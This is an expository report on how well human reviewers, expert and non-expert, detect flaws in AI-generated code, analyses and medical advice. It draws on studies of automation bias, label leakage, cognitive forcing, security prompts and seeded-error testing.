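Suppose 2% of an AI's reports contain a serious flaw, a check finds half of them, and each missed flaw would cost the company £500. Checking a report then saves £5 on average. If the check takes 20 minutes of a manager's time, worth £10, the manager is right to skip it. If a missed flaw would cost £20,000, the same check saves £200 on average and is well worth making.

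If the manager is a non-expert who would find only one flaw in 20, checking a report with £500 at stake saves 50p on average. The fewer flaws a reviewer can find, the more sense it makes to approve the work without looking. But other people then learn nothing from the approval beyond how reliable the AI is in general.

Non-experts can also make answers worse by overruling the AI. When participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues changed the AI's multiple-choice answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI had been right on 39% of those questions. In the first law-school test study, people working with ChatGPT scored slightly lower than ChatGPT did alone.

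Some of the errors described earlier are harder to explain as attempts to save time. The programmers who judged assertions and the consultants who recommended the wrong clothing brand had little reason to rush, though they may have had reason to trust the AI when they were unsure.

Researchers could separate sensible trust from misplaced trust by varying how often the AI is right and letting reviewers see the results. Sensible reviewers would check more when the AI makes more mistakes or when mistakes cost more. The film experiments varied only the cost, and people responded in the right direction but too weakly to avoid losing money.

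Confidence ratings could also help if the share of flawed items is realistic. Someone who accepts everything from an AI that is right 95% of the time should be 95% confident in each item, including the wrong ones. That person would be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing correct items from flawed ones, but would look badly overconfident in an experiment where half or more of the items are flawed. A fair test would check whether reviewers' confidence exceeds the AI's success rate on a typical sample of its work.

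In one study, people trusted a 115-word AI answer more than a nine-word one, although the extra words did not help them tell whether it was right. This is hard to explain as efficient use of time, because people who simply relied on the AI's general record would have trusted both answers equally.

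## How much expertise protects a reviewer

If reviewers approve flawed work because they can't judge it, an obvious remedy is to use reviewers who can. Expertise might lower the false acceptance rate, make reviewers' confidence more informative, do both, or do neither. False rejection matters too, because a reviewer who distrusts AI and rejects most of its work will rarely approve a flawed item, even if they know nothing about the task.

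Ma and colleagues come closest to testing this on the kind of work agents now produce. They split their 20 professionals into eight experts and 12 non-experts at the widest gap in their self-rated data-science skills. Everyone had half an hour to use the same agent (GitHub Copilot running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6) to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company.

### A model that predicts its own invention

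The data showed how employees spent their working time, such as weekly hours in meetings and on email, but not who had left. The researchers told participants this in the instructions and asked them to construct or simulate the missing column. When the researchers gave an agent only the instructions, it invented the outcome from some of the columns and then trained a model to predict that outcome from the same columns, a mistake data scientists call label leakage.

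Suppose the agent decides that anyone who spends more than 20 hours a week in meetings counts as having left. It then trains a model to predict who left from their meeting hours. For five hypothetical employees, the results might look like this:

| Employee | Weekly meeting hours | Outcome the agent invented | Model's prediction | What really happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 26 | Left | Left | Stayed |
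| Ben | 23 | Left | Left | Left |
| Cara | 14 | Stayed | Stayed | Left |
| Dev | 11 | Stayed | Stayed | Stayed |
| Eva | 8 | Stayed | Stayed | Left |

The model learns the 20-hour rule, so its accuracy in the notebook is 100% when measured against the invented outcomes. But it is right about what really happened in only two cases out of five. If the agent also switches a tenth of the invented outcomes at random to make them look more natural, the measured accuracy falls to about 90%, which is more believable but just as meaningless. The usual safeguard, testing the model on employees left out of its training data, doesn't expose the problem because the agent invented their outcomes with the same rule.

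Simulating the missing column is a legitimate way to show that a prototype's code runs, but it is a mistake to treat the resulting accuracy, which was typically around 90% or higher, as evidence that the model can predict departures.

Fifteen participants got as far as training a model, and 11 of their notebooks had this flaw. None of those 11 noticed it. Ma and colleagues used an AI model to draft the grades, but it sometimes missed the flaw too, so they had to correct those scores by hand.

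### What the experts did better

After the session, the researchers checked whether participants could describe their model, say how they constructed the outcome and which columns they used to predict it, and recognise that the data did not record who left. They also checked whether participants knew if their model had leakage. Separately, they graded each notebook for completeness (whether it contained the required parts) and validity (whether it avoided serious errors of method).

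| Measure | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Average understanding score | 51% | 22% |
| Could explain which columns their model used | 4 of 7 | 1 of 10 |
| Recognised the circularity | 2 people | Nobody |
| Trained a model with label leakage | 4 of 6 | 7 of 9 |
| Average validity score | 59% | 50% |
| Ran the whole analysis and showed example outputs | 2 of 8 | 6 of 12 |

The experts understood much more about what they had made, but their notebooks were only slightly sounder. If one more expert had submitted a model with leakage, the experts would have had a higher rate of leakage than the other group. The gap in understanding is also uncertain, because a rough test using the published averages and spreads gives a p-value of about 0.12.

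The non-experts' notebooks were 14.6 percentage points more complete on average, so a manager who judged notebooks by completeness would have tended to prefer the non-experts' work.

The leakage figures show that data-science experience did not reliably keep a well-known error out of the finished work. They are not false acceptance rates, because participants were building something under time pressure, and some might have found the flaw given a day to check.

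### Experts who did not look

Three of the eight experts scored zero for understanding. One was a senior data scientist with more than ten years in the role, who handed the work to three subagents (agents that the main agent directs). He did not look at their intermediate steps and ran out of time to review the result. He told the researchers, "I don't verify thousands of lines of code," and said he usually worked this way.

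Four other experts explored the data first, steered the choice of method and challenged what the agent produced, which took up most of their half hour. No non-expert reviewed the agent's work as critically. The four experts' notebooks averaged 16% for completeness, compared with 79% for the nine people, three of them experts, who gave the output only a surface review.

The same trade-off between understanding and finishing appears across the whole group. The seven participants with the highest understanding scores had notebooks that were 30% complete on average, compared with 76% for the other 11 whom the researchers could score (p = 0.015). An organisation that rewards finished work will therefore discourage the behaviour that lets experts use what they know.

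### Flaws that experts missed as well

Without AI, participants reviewed a flawed plan and notebook about which employees used Copilot and how this related to their meetings and emails. More than half of the participants caught most of the errors that were visible in the text. For example, 70% objected to leaving people who didn't use Copilot out of the analysis. Almost nobody caught errors that required comparing a claim with the evidence for it. The notebook reported correlations of about −0.005, which means practically no relationship, but the accompanying text explained what a negative correlation would mean. None of the 20 participants, expert or not, pointed this out. Some may have noticed it without mentioning it in their written comments, but it is unlikely that all the experts did.

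### Trust, confidence and self-knowledge

Before the session, participants rated how much they trusted AI with data-science work and how comfortable they were delegating to it. Those with more trust were considerably more confident in their output afterwards (a correlation of 0.68), but their notebooks were not clearly more complete or valid. Participants' confidence therefore reflected their attitude to AI more than the quality of their work.

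Participants with more expertise tended to trust AI more (a correlation of 0.51), and only one of the eight experts was in the low-trust group. This study can't establish whether expertise improves calibration, because the correlation between trust and confidence doesn't show whether experts' confidence matched their results better than non-experts' did.

One study suggests that non-experts overestimate how closely they supervise AI. Participants rated their usual involvement on a five-point scale, and the researchers rated what they saw in the session on the same scale. Seven of the 12 non-experts claimed more involvement than the researchers observed, and none claimed less. Among the experts, three claimed more and five claimed less. The task was unfamiliar to many participants, so some may supervise AI more closely in their normal work, but a non-expert's assurance that they check everything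 is still weak evidence that they do.

Ma and colleagues describe their findings as hypotheses for larger studies to test. They observed only 20 people from one company, doing one task with one agent.

### Experience in the coding and consulting studies

The security experiment by Perry and colleagues also suggests that relevant knowledge helps somewhat. On the encryption task, participants with security experience copied 9% of the assistant's outputs into their code, compared with 22% for those without, and the database task showed a similar gap. But the two groups copied at about the same rate when signing messages (17% and 15%) and restricting file access (5% each). Across all the tasks, people who had never taken a security class had about half the odds of writing a secure answer. This effect was roughly as large as the estimated effect of using AI, but only just statistically significant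 (p = 0.049).

Kaufman and Murali found no such benefit from experience when programmers judged assertions. Skill in Python, practice at writing assertions and use of AI models made no detectable difference either. However, everyone in the experiment could read Python, so it doesn't show that someone who can't program would have done equally well.

The BCG consultants who recommended the wrong clothing brand while using GPT-4 are the clearest example of people failing at work they could do, since most of their colleagues solved the case without AI.

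These studies measure expertise in different ways, which may explain part of the disagreement. A computer security class teaches people about particular flaws, such as SQL injection, that they may not encounter in ten years of programming.

### Radiologists given wrong advice

Medical researchers have tested the effect of expertise more directly, by showing doctors cases with right or wrong AI advice and comparing doctors at different stages of training. Atman, Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents 15 written breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Each case had two versions, one with a suitable estimate and one with a misleading estimate, and each resident saw one of them at random. The ten advanced residents had all completed a rotation in breast radiology.

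*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 real mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Experiment | Readers | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atman and colleagues | Early-stage residents | 77% | 45% |
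| Atman and colleagues | Advanced residents | 91% | 89% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The residents' figures measure how often they recommended the right next step, such as a biopsy. Wrong advice cut early-stage residents' share of correct decisions on malignant cases from 92% to 48%, but hardly affected the advanced group.

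Expertise also made the residents' confidence more informative. They rated their confidence in each AI estimate from 1 to 5. Advanced residents' median rating was 5 for right estimates and 1 for wrong ones, while early-stage residents' was 4 for right estimates and 3 for wrong ones. This is the best evidence here that expertise can both reduce false acceptance and improve discrimination.

The test was fairly easy for anyone with the right training, though. The misleading estimates differed from the suitable ones by at least 33 percentage points, and the written cases described what the images showed, so nobody had to find a tumour in an image. ChatGPT had also generated the cases, and two radiologists decided the right answers.

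The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study had to interpret the mammograms themselves, and even the very experienced ones were right less than half the time when the AI's advice was wrong. When the advice was correct, all three experience groups did almost equally well. A manager who had only seen these radiologists work with an accurate AI could not have told which of them would do best when it was wrong.

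Among fully qualified doctors, further experience may matter less than how the AI presents its answer. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave US radiologists advice from GPT-4 in different formats. The formats had largely the same effects across levels of experience, and for both general and specialised radiologists. When GPT-4 listed five possible diagnoses and put a wrong one first, radiologists adopted it in 63% to 80% of cases. When it gave a single wrong diagnosis, with or without step-by-step reasoning, they adopted it in about 25% to 31%. GPT-4 did not make the same mistakes in every format, so differences between the cases may explain some of this gap.

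Training in the use of AI doesn't guarantee protection either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output. Doctors who received only unaltered advice from ChatGPT scored 85% on diagnostic reasoning, while those who received advice with deliberate errors in half of the cases scored 73%.

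A wider review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), supports a modest protective effect. It covered 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. Five studies found that experts followed AI advice less often than non-experts, and five others found no clear relationship. Only two examined whether experts were less likely to follow wrong advice, and both found that they were.

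### When experts reject good advice

Going along with AI less often helps only when the AI is wrong. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear conditions from images and then saw an AI's diagnosis. When the two differed, professors switched to the AI's answer in 66% of cases, compared with 84% for senior residents and 80% for junior ones. The professors rejected the AI's answer 26 times and were right in only 11 of those cases.

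*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* reports a similar problem among doctors examining the oesophagus. Experts were more likely than non-experts to change a correct diagnosis to a wrong one even though the AI's suggestion was correct (p = 0.042).

As AI improves, experts will be wrong in a larger share of their disagreements with it. An expert reviewer could then have a low false acceptance rate and still make the results worse by rejecting sound work.

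### Less experienced doctors who asked for help

Inexperienced people can partly make up for what they don't know by asking someone who does. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 doctors in a simulated ward chose doses of two treatments for a mannequin patient. They then saw an AI's recommended doses, which were sometimes dangerously high or low.

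Doctors with at least five years in intensive care stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, and junior doctors stopped 79%, a difference that could be due to chance. The juniors asked for a second opinion more often (70% compared with 28%). The juniors either stopped the recommendation or asked for a second opinion in 94% of the unsafe cases, and the seniors did so in 91%.

This is encouraging, but if doctors ask for help in 70% of cases, a senior doctor still has to look at most of the work. Extreme doses are also easier to recognise than subtle errors, and all of these doctors had worked in intensive care. A marketing manager reviewing a statistical model may not realise there is anything to ask about.

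### Knowledge, habits and time

Expertise could protect reviewers because they know more, have better checking habits, or take longer. The evidence favours knowledge as the explanation, though knowledge helps only if the expert examines the work.

*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), a survey of people who write code for research, found that ways of checking AI output varied little with programming experience. More than half of respondents reported running the code. This suggests that checking habits are not the main reason expertise helps reviewers. Confidence did vary with experience. Less experienced programmers were more confident in the AI than in themselves, and this reversed at about four years of experience. The answers are self-reported, however, and two people who both run the code may notice very different things.

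The doctors in the simulated ward also seem to have relied on what they already knew. Some wore eye-tracking glasses, which showed that they looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones. But they did not look back at the patient's chart or monitor any more often when a recommendation was unsafe.

In the study by Ma and colleagues, good habits did little for participants who lacked knowledge. One designer read through the agent's output but admitted that she could not "really pick out issues", and another read most of it line by line. Both scored 38% for validity, below the non-experts' average. A third designer spent the session asking the agent sensible questions about the method, but built almost nothing and could not recall the details afterwards. Two other non-experts had the AI check its own work and handed in complete notebooks, but neither caught the leakage.

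Extra time is a weaker explanation. The programmers who spent longer on wrong assertions may already have been suspicious, and the consultants had time to spare. More time is likely to help reviewers who know what to look for, such as the experts who ran out of time with most of their notebook unfinished.

A reviewer's job title and years of experience are therefore less useful for deciding whether to rely on an approval than knowing whether the reviewer is familiar with the kinds of flaw the work could contain and examined the parts where those flaws would appear. Even experts may no longer examine those parts. One of the data scientists who steered the agent most closely in the experiment said that in daily work, he and his colleagues now read summaries instead of the code and its output.

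## Ways of working that help a non-expert find errors

Non-experts can't learn statistics or computer security before every review, but they can change how they review. Some methods make them more careful, and others supply knowledge they lack.

### Looking harder and knowing what to look for

Looking more carefully can help a great deal when reviewers already know enough to recognize an error. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) describes an experiment in which developers often missed a well-known, easily detected vulnerability. When the researchers told developers that the code contained a vulnerability, many more found it. *Less is More* (Braz and Aeberhard, 2022) tested a milder prompt on 150 participants, most of them experienced developers. Asking them to focus on security made them eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Adding a checklist brought no significant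 further improvement, even when it covered the vulnerabilities in that code.

Many of these developers could evidently recognise the flaw but hadn't been looking for it. A marketing manager might look just as hard after the same request and still not know what a vulnerability looks like. In simplified form:

*chance of catching a flaw = chance of knowing about that kind of flaw × chance that someone who knows about it looks for it*

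Suppose 80% of developers know about a flaw, but only 10% of those who know about it look for it. Then 8% catch it. If a reminder raises the 10% to 80%, 64% catch it, eight times as many. If only 5% of managers know about the flaw, the same reminder also raises their detection rate eightfold, from 0.5% to 4%. The other 96% still miss it, mostly because reviewers who don't know about the flaw can't recognise it, however carefully they look.

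A reviewer may notice a flaw's effects without understanding its cause. Someone who has never heard of a weighted average can see that an AI's sales total doesn't match the company's accounts. Security flaws rarely have such visible effects.

### A review in six steps

In a hypothetical example, the manager of a gym chain asks an AI agent for a web page listing members who haven't visited for 60 days. She also wants to know whether reminder emails reduce cancellations. She could review the result in this order:

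1. Write down what must be true before reading the output. Each member should appear only once, and nobody who joined less than 60 days ago should be on the list.
2. Judge the question before seeing the AI's answer. She guesses that about 400 members have stopped coming. The AI's list has 1,130 names.
3. Look for a case that would break the result. She searches for a man who joined last week and hasn't visited yet. He is on the list, because the code treats a missing visit date as a very old one.
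4. Run the code or recompute one figure independently. After the AI has fixed the fault, she counts the absent members at the smallest gym from its door records and gets 38, the same as the new list.
5. List what she cannot judge. She doesn't know whether outsiders could open the page, or whether the emails caused the fall in cancellations that the AI reports.
6. Pass those items to people who can judge them, in this case a developer and an analyst.

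There appears to be no trial of the whole sequence, so the evidence comes from experiments on single steps or related tasks.

Written requirements give the reviewer a standard independent of the AI's account of its work. In the experiment on assertions, comparing each clause with the requirements helped programmers notice a missing condition. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which splitting a data analysis into editable subgoals and assumptions made people better at verifying and steering the AI's output. Listing the requirements for a small task takes a few minutes, but the list contains only what the reviewer thinks of. The gym manager's list, for example, doesn't cover who can open the page.

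### Judging the question first

Answering before seeing the AI's answer is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think when they might otherwise just accept a suggestion. Some versions make them commit to an answer, and others make them wait.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, ran the experiment that most later work cites. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong. These are the results for the questions on which it was wrong:

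| Condition | Followed the wrong suggestion | Chose the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 49% |
| AI with an explanation | 64% | 8% |
| AI with cognitive forcing | 48% | 27% |

Forcing reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points, a small to moderate effect (0.36 standard deviations). But people still did much worse than those who never saw the wrong suggestion. Across all the questions, forcing made almost no difference (57% right, compared with 56% with an explanation). This implies that it lowered accuracy by roughly five percentage points when the AI was correct.

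Users in this experiment rated the cognitive forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), but their trust in the AI and willingness to use it frequently were not significantly lower, although later papers often say that users dislike cognitive forcing. People who liked or trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so how much users like a design is a poor basis for choosing it.

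Forcing designs have not helped in every study. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and none of three forcing designs reduced the bias from AI recommendations. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give language models, cites work in which forcing made overreliance worse.

Tests with language models have also been disappointing. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review GPT-4o's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained deliberate errors. Before giving a final verdict, some participants answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some answered questions about what would happen if a step changed, some answered both kinds, and some answered none.

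People who considered assumptions accepted flawed work least often, and those who considered changed steps accepted it most often. The difference between these two groups was significant (p = 0.008), but neither differed significantly from the group without questions. The study therefore doesn't show that assumption questions work better than no questions, although its abstract says they "most effectively reduced overreliance".

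A further analysis adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, and found that the odds of an accurate verdict were 55% lower with the assumption questions than with none. But it also reversed the unadjusted result that people judged sound work more accurately than flawed work, so Ghosh and colleagues may have coded the outcome the wrong way round. Participants thought the questions about changed steps were more helpful, although people who answered them accepted flawed work most often.

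In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) tested whether thinking about a subject before using AI makes people better reviewers. They had 398 people write an essay about the four-day working week. One group could have Gemini 3.1 Pro write text from the start, while another could only discuss the essay with it until they had written down a position and a supporting argument. Everyone then judged eight short AI-written passages on the same subject, four of which contained planted errors. They had the source material but could not use AI for this part.

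Both groups caught about 49% of the errors. Those who had to think first took 17 minutes on average to judge the passages, compared with 22 for the others. They were also better at naming the type of error they had caught (90% compared with 78%). They reported more effort while writing (5.2 out of 7, compared with 4.5), but not significantly more frustration.

When the reviewer has some idea of the answer, a rough guess like the gym manager's is worth making, because it takes a minute and can expose a result that is far too high or low. The case for requiring a long form is weaker. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that experienced reviewers may learn to fill compulsory steps with meaningless text, and that if an impossible deadline isn't relaxed, the added steps may leave less time for the most serious cases.

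### Breaking the result and recomputing a figure

Developers in the assertion experiment looked for counterexamples mostly when they already suspected an error. Requiring reviewers to try at least one difficult case would make them also test work that looks right. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests asking reviewers to name the failure they expect before they see the test results, but reports no trial of this.

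Non-experts can try test cases that require little technical knowledge, such as an empty list, a repeated name, a missing date or a value exactly at the limit. The gym manager could check whether the page lists someone who last visited exactly 60 days ago. Each case takes a few minutes, but she has to know what the right result is.

Recomputing a figure can expose an error that a non-expert wouldn't recognise in the code. For example, they can see that a program's count disagrees with the door records without understanding how the program handles missing dates. The effort this takes depends on the figure. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 people in total, in which an AI's explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task alone.

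Reviewers can check a figure more easily if they ask for the records or documents behind it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites a study by Kim and colleagues in which people relied less on wrong answers when the AI listed its sources. Someone still has to open the source, because a real document may not support the claim.

Experts can make comparisons that non-experts wouldn't think of. *Vibe coding* (2025) describes experienced programmers checking names in AI-written code against other files in the project and external documentation. A non-expert may have the same files but not know which ones to check.

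### Asking the AI to check security

A non-expert can also ask the AI to supply the missing knowledge. Mousavi and colleagues tested this after their experiment with professional developers by adding a request to the 38 saved Copilot conversations to review the code and improve it "based on security best practices".

| Flaw | Result of the request |
|---|---|
| Outdated or unspecified connection protocol | Fixed in 13 of 14 cases |
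| Program accepts any server certificate | Fixed in the only case |
| Program doesn't check that the certificate matches the server's name | Fixed in 42% of cases, with relevant advice in 45% of the rest |
| Program's secret key stored without protection | Relevant advice, but no fix |
| Users' access tokens stored without encryption | Inadequate suggestions, such as hidden files |
| No random value to prevent forged requests | No fix or advice |
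| No check that the login service is genuine | No fix or advice |
| No proof that the program finishing the login is the one that started it | No fix or advice |

The request was one sentence long and required no knowledge of certificates or protocols. But a non-expert who saw several improvements could easily conclude that the code was now secure, even though every Gmail program still had the last three flaws in the table. About a third of the programs without a server-name check got neither a fix nor relevant advice.

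One developer began by telling Copilot to act as a security expert. Its first answer still contained all three connection flaws, including accepting any certificate, which it fixed only when he asked it to double-check. A single case can't establish which instruction works better, but it shows that assigning an expert role doesn't guarantee expert work.

Copilot was running GPT-4o, so newer models might find more. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, with the security requirements in the original request. Andročec wrote 100 specifications for web applications and had each model's coding agent build every one twice, once with a paragraph of security requirements and once without. He then ran the same automated scanners on all 400 applications.

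| Measure | Without security paragraph | With security paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Average scanner findings per application | About 20 | About 13.5 |
| High-severity findings in the applications' own code | 103 | 54 |
| Average number of outside packages requested per application | About 3 | About 6 |
| High-severity warnings about outside packages | 198 | 344 |

After adjusting for differences between applications, Andročec estimates that the paragraph reduced findings by 35%. To provide the protections, the agents also installed more packages, which are software written by other people. They often added login or session packages to applications that had no users or accounts. The number of warnings per package did not rise, but a non-expert reading the application's own code would not see the risks from the added packages.

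Some high-severity warnings came only from packages added with the security paragraph, and three packages accounted for all of them. Twelve applications that used alternatives to these three had no high-severity package warnings. Naming safer packages in the request might therefore help, although someone would need to know which ones to name.

Mousavi and colleagues had people read the code for specific flaws. Andročec instead counted scanner findings that nobody had confirmed as real vulnerabilities, so a 35% fall in findings does not mean 35% fewer vulnerabilities.

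Both results suggest that a general request works best for standard protections. Most of the reduction in Andročec's experiment was in items such as missing security settings, and the estimated effect was smaller for more complex applications. He also cites a test in which agents added features to existing projects. Only 11.8% of the best agent's solutions were secure, and hints about vulnerabilities did not solve the problem.

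The paragraph raised Claude's median building time from three minutes to nearly six, and GPT-5.5's from just over two minutes to nearly three. The added time is short, and an expert can write the paragraph once for many people to reuse. AI-written critiques and formal proofs of correctness can also supply knowledge.

### Passing on what one cannot judge

No trial seems to have asked reviewers to list what they cannot judge and pass it on, so the nearest evidence is indirect. Junior doctors in the simulated intensive care ward often asked for a second opinion, but people in the film quiz rarely admitted they didn't know once an AI had given them an answer. A form with a required space for "cannot judge" might help, but only if reviewers fill it in honestly.

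Reviewers who have never heard of a flaw can still list the whole area it belongs to as one they can't judge. The gym manager can write "I can't judge whether this page is secure" without knowing about forged requests. For an analysis, she could ask herself whether she can judge where the data came from, what the AI removed and whether the conclusion follows. The main drawback is that this takes an expert's time, and more of it with each area the manager has to pass on.

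An AI could do some of this work by declining to answer when it is unsure. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested how people respond to such a system by having 455 people make eight personal-finance decisions. One group received AI advice on every decision. The researchers told the other group that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and the AI withheld advice on two of the first six decisions.

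Everyone received advice on the last two decisions. The table shows how often people changed their answer to follow it. The self-rated experts are the roughly one quarter of participants who rated their own financial skill highest.

| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | 38% | 53% |
| Everyone else | 73% | 68% |

The two groups responded differently (p = 0.016), though the fall among everyone else could be due to chance. How expert people thought they were seemed to matter more than their actual skill, because the effect did not depend on how often their own first answers were right. Self-rated experts also found the advice less demanding to deal with when the AI sometimes declined (2.1 out of 5, compared with 2.6).

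This experiment does not show that abstention helps people find errors, because the AI declined questions at random and all the advice it gave was sound. An AI that withheld its least reliable answers would help reviewers. If it withheld reliable answers instead, self-rated experts might accept more of its remaining errors.

### Training and warnings

Training could make reviewers more careful, teach them about particular flaws, or do both. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in which 20 hours of AI training did not fully protect doctors from wrong advice. About 70% of the doctors chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no untrained comparison group, so the training may have reduced the harm or made no difference.

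*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) compared two groups totaling 274 people. One group learned about language models by playing the part of one being trained. Afterwards, they rated their own knowledge of AI higher than the comparison group did (55.2 compared with 51.4). But trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups, perhaps because the comparison group's material also discussed AI's limitations. The study was about persuasion and did not measure whether either group became better at finding errors.

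The warning in the prompting overview for BCG's consultants did not help them, but asking people to focus on security greatly improved their detection of vulnerabilities. They then knew where to look, and many already knew what a vulnerability looked like. A general warning that AI makes mistakes gives people no guidance on where to look or how to recognize an error.

Even a useful reminder may lose its effect with repetition, which a single session can't show. Over the reviews Yu and colleagues analysed, the time taken to review agent-written changes rose about 3.5-fold while comments became rarer. They interpret this as a sign that changes waited longer in a queue and got less attention once opened.

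## Testing whether a reviewer's approval carries information

Reminders and better procedures may make reviewers more careful, but an employer can't tell from the reviewers' confidence whether this has worked. An approval is informative only if the reviewer approves sound work more often than flawed work. To find out, the employer has to give the reviewer work whose flaws are already known.

### What an approval is worth

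Let *p* be the share of items that are flawed before review, *m* the false acceptance rate, and *a* the share of sound items that the reviewer approves. Of all the items, the reviewer approves a share *p·m* that are flawed and a share (1 − *p*)·*a* that are sound. The share of approved items that are flawed is therefore:

*p·m / (p·m + (1 − p)·a)*

The programmers in Kaufman and Murali's experiment accepted 51% of incorrect assertions and 74% of correct ones. The rates for whole features or business reports could be quite different. Suppose a reviewer with the programmers' rates checks 2,000 items, of which 40% are flawed. The reviewer approves 408 of the 800 flawed items and 888 of the 1,200 sound ones, so 31.5% of the approved items are flawed. If only 5% of the items are flawed, the reviewer approves 51 of the 100 flawed ones and 1,406 of the 1,900 sound ones, so 3.5% of the approved items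 are flawed.

The calculation is simpler with odds, the number of flawed items for each sound one. An approval multiplies the odds by *m/a*, which is 0.69 for this reviewer, no matter how common flaws are. The ratio is 1 for someone who approves everything or decides by tossing a coin, so their approvals carry no information. The closer the ratio is to 0, the more strongly an approval indicates that the item is sound.

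Refusals can be uninformative too. When 5% of the items are flawed, the reviewer in the example refuses 49 flawed items and 494 sound ones, so about nine in ten refused items are sound.

### Better models with the same reviewer

The table compares this reviewer with a hypothetical stronger one, who approves 10% of flawed items and 95% of sound ones.

| Flawed before review | Flawed among items the weaker reviewer approves | Flawed among items the stronger reviewer approves |
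|---|---|---|
| 40% | 31.5% | 6.6% |
| 20% | 14.7% | 2.6% |
| 5% | 3.5% | 0.6% |

If a new model cuts the share of flawed items from 40% to 5%, the weaker reviewer's approved work will contain a smaller share of flawed items than the stronger reviewer's did with the old model, although the weaker reviewer has not become any better at finding flaws. Even without review, only 5% of the new model's items would be flawed, compared with 6.6% of the items the stronger reviewer approved from the old model. An employer who finds few faults in approved work therefore can't conclude that the reviewers are good.

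This matters when the AI gets a task it does badly. The share of flawed items may then jump back to 40% without anyone noticing, and the only protection is the reviewer's ability to tell flawed work from sound work.

### Whether people miss more flaws when flaws are rare

The table assumes that the reviewer's two rates stay the same as flaws become rarer. Better models may leave mainly the flaws that are hardest to spot, which would raise the false acceptance rate. People may also miss a larger share of flaws simply because flaws are rare.

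Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of a hospital's breast-screening service over nine months. Cancer remained rare, at about 1% of cases, and none of the 14 radiologists reported recognising an inserted case. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in a single session, where half the cases had cancer.

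| Measure | Routine screening (about 1% with cancer) | Test session (50% with cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases flagged | 20% | 27% |

Calling a mammogram clear is like approving a piece of work. By the formula above, a clear verdict cut the odds of cancer to 16% of their earlier value in the test session, but only to 38% in routine screening. The 15 cancers that radiologists missed in routine screening were visible, since at least one of the six readers found each of them in the test session, and seven were found by all six.

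The radiologists also knew that the session was a study and that no patient depended on it, so rarity was not the only difference. Evans and colleagues argue that this knowledge should have made them less motivated rather than more accurate. Laboratory evidence also supports rarity as the cause. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images containing the target fell from 50% to 1%.

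*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one (a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations), but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. The shift was not reliably smaller for professionals than for novices. Small studies tended to report the largest shifts, so the average may be exaggerated.

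All of this research concerns searching images, and reading code or a sales analysis may be different. The shift was larger when people were told after each item whether they had been right, and reviewers of AI work seldom get that feedback. Caruso and colleagues describe sorting tasks in which people without feedback shifted the opposite way, counting more borderline items as the rare kind. A reviewer who rarely sees a flaw could therefore become either too lenient or too fussy.

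### Running a test with seeded errors

The best flaws to seed are mistakes that the AI has made and an expert has caught, because invented ones may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. If there is no record of such mistakes, an expert can write plausible ones. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) seeded an AI-written brief on three companies' results with figures from the wrong period or company, year-to-date totals in place of quarterly ones, transposed digits, and margins calculated from the wrong number.

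That test was for an AI reviewer, which caught every flaw when it could look up nine figures in the companies' accounts. A person could catch those flaws the same way, so a test for people who review business analyses should also include wrong conclusions drawn from correct figures, such as crediting a loyalty scheme with spending its members would have done anyway.

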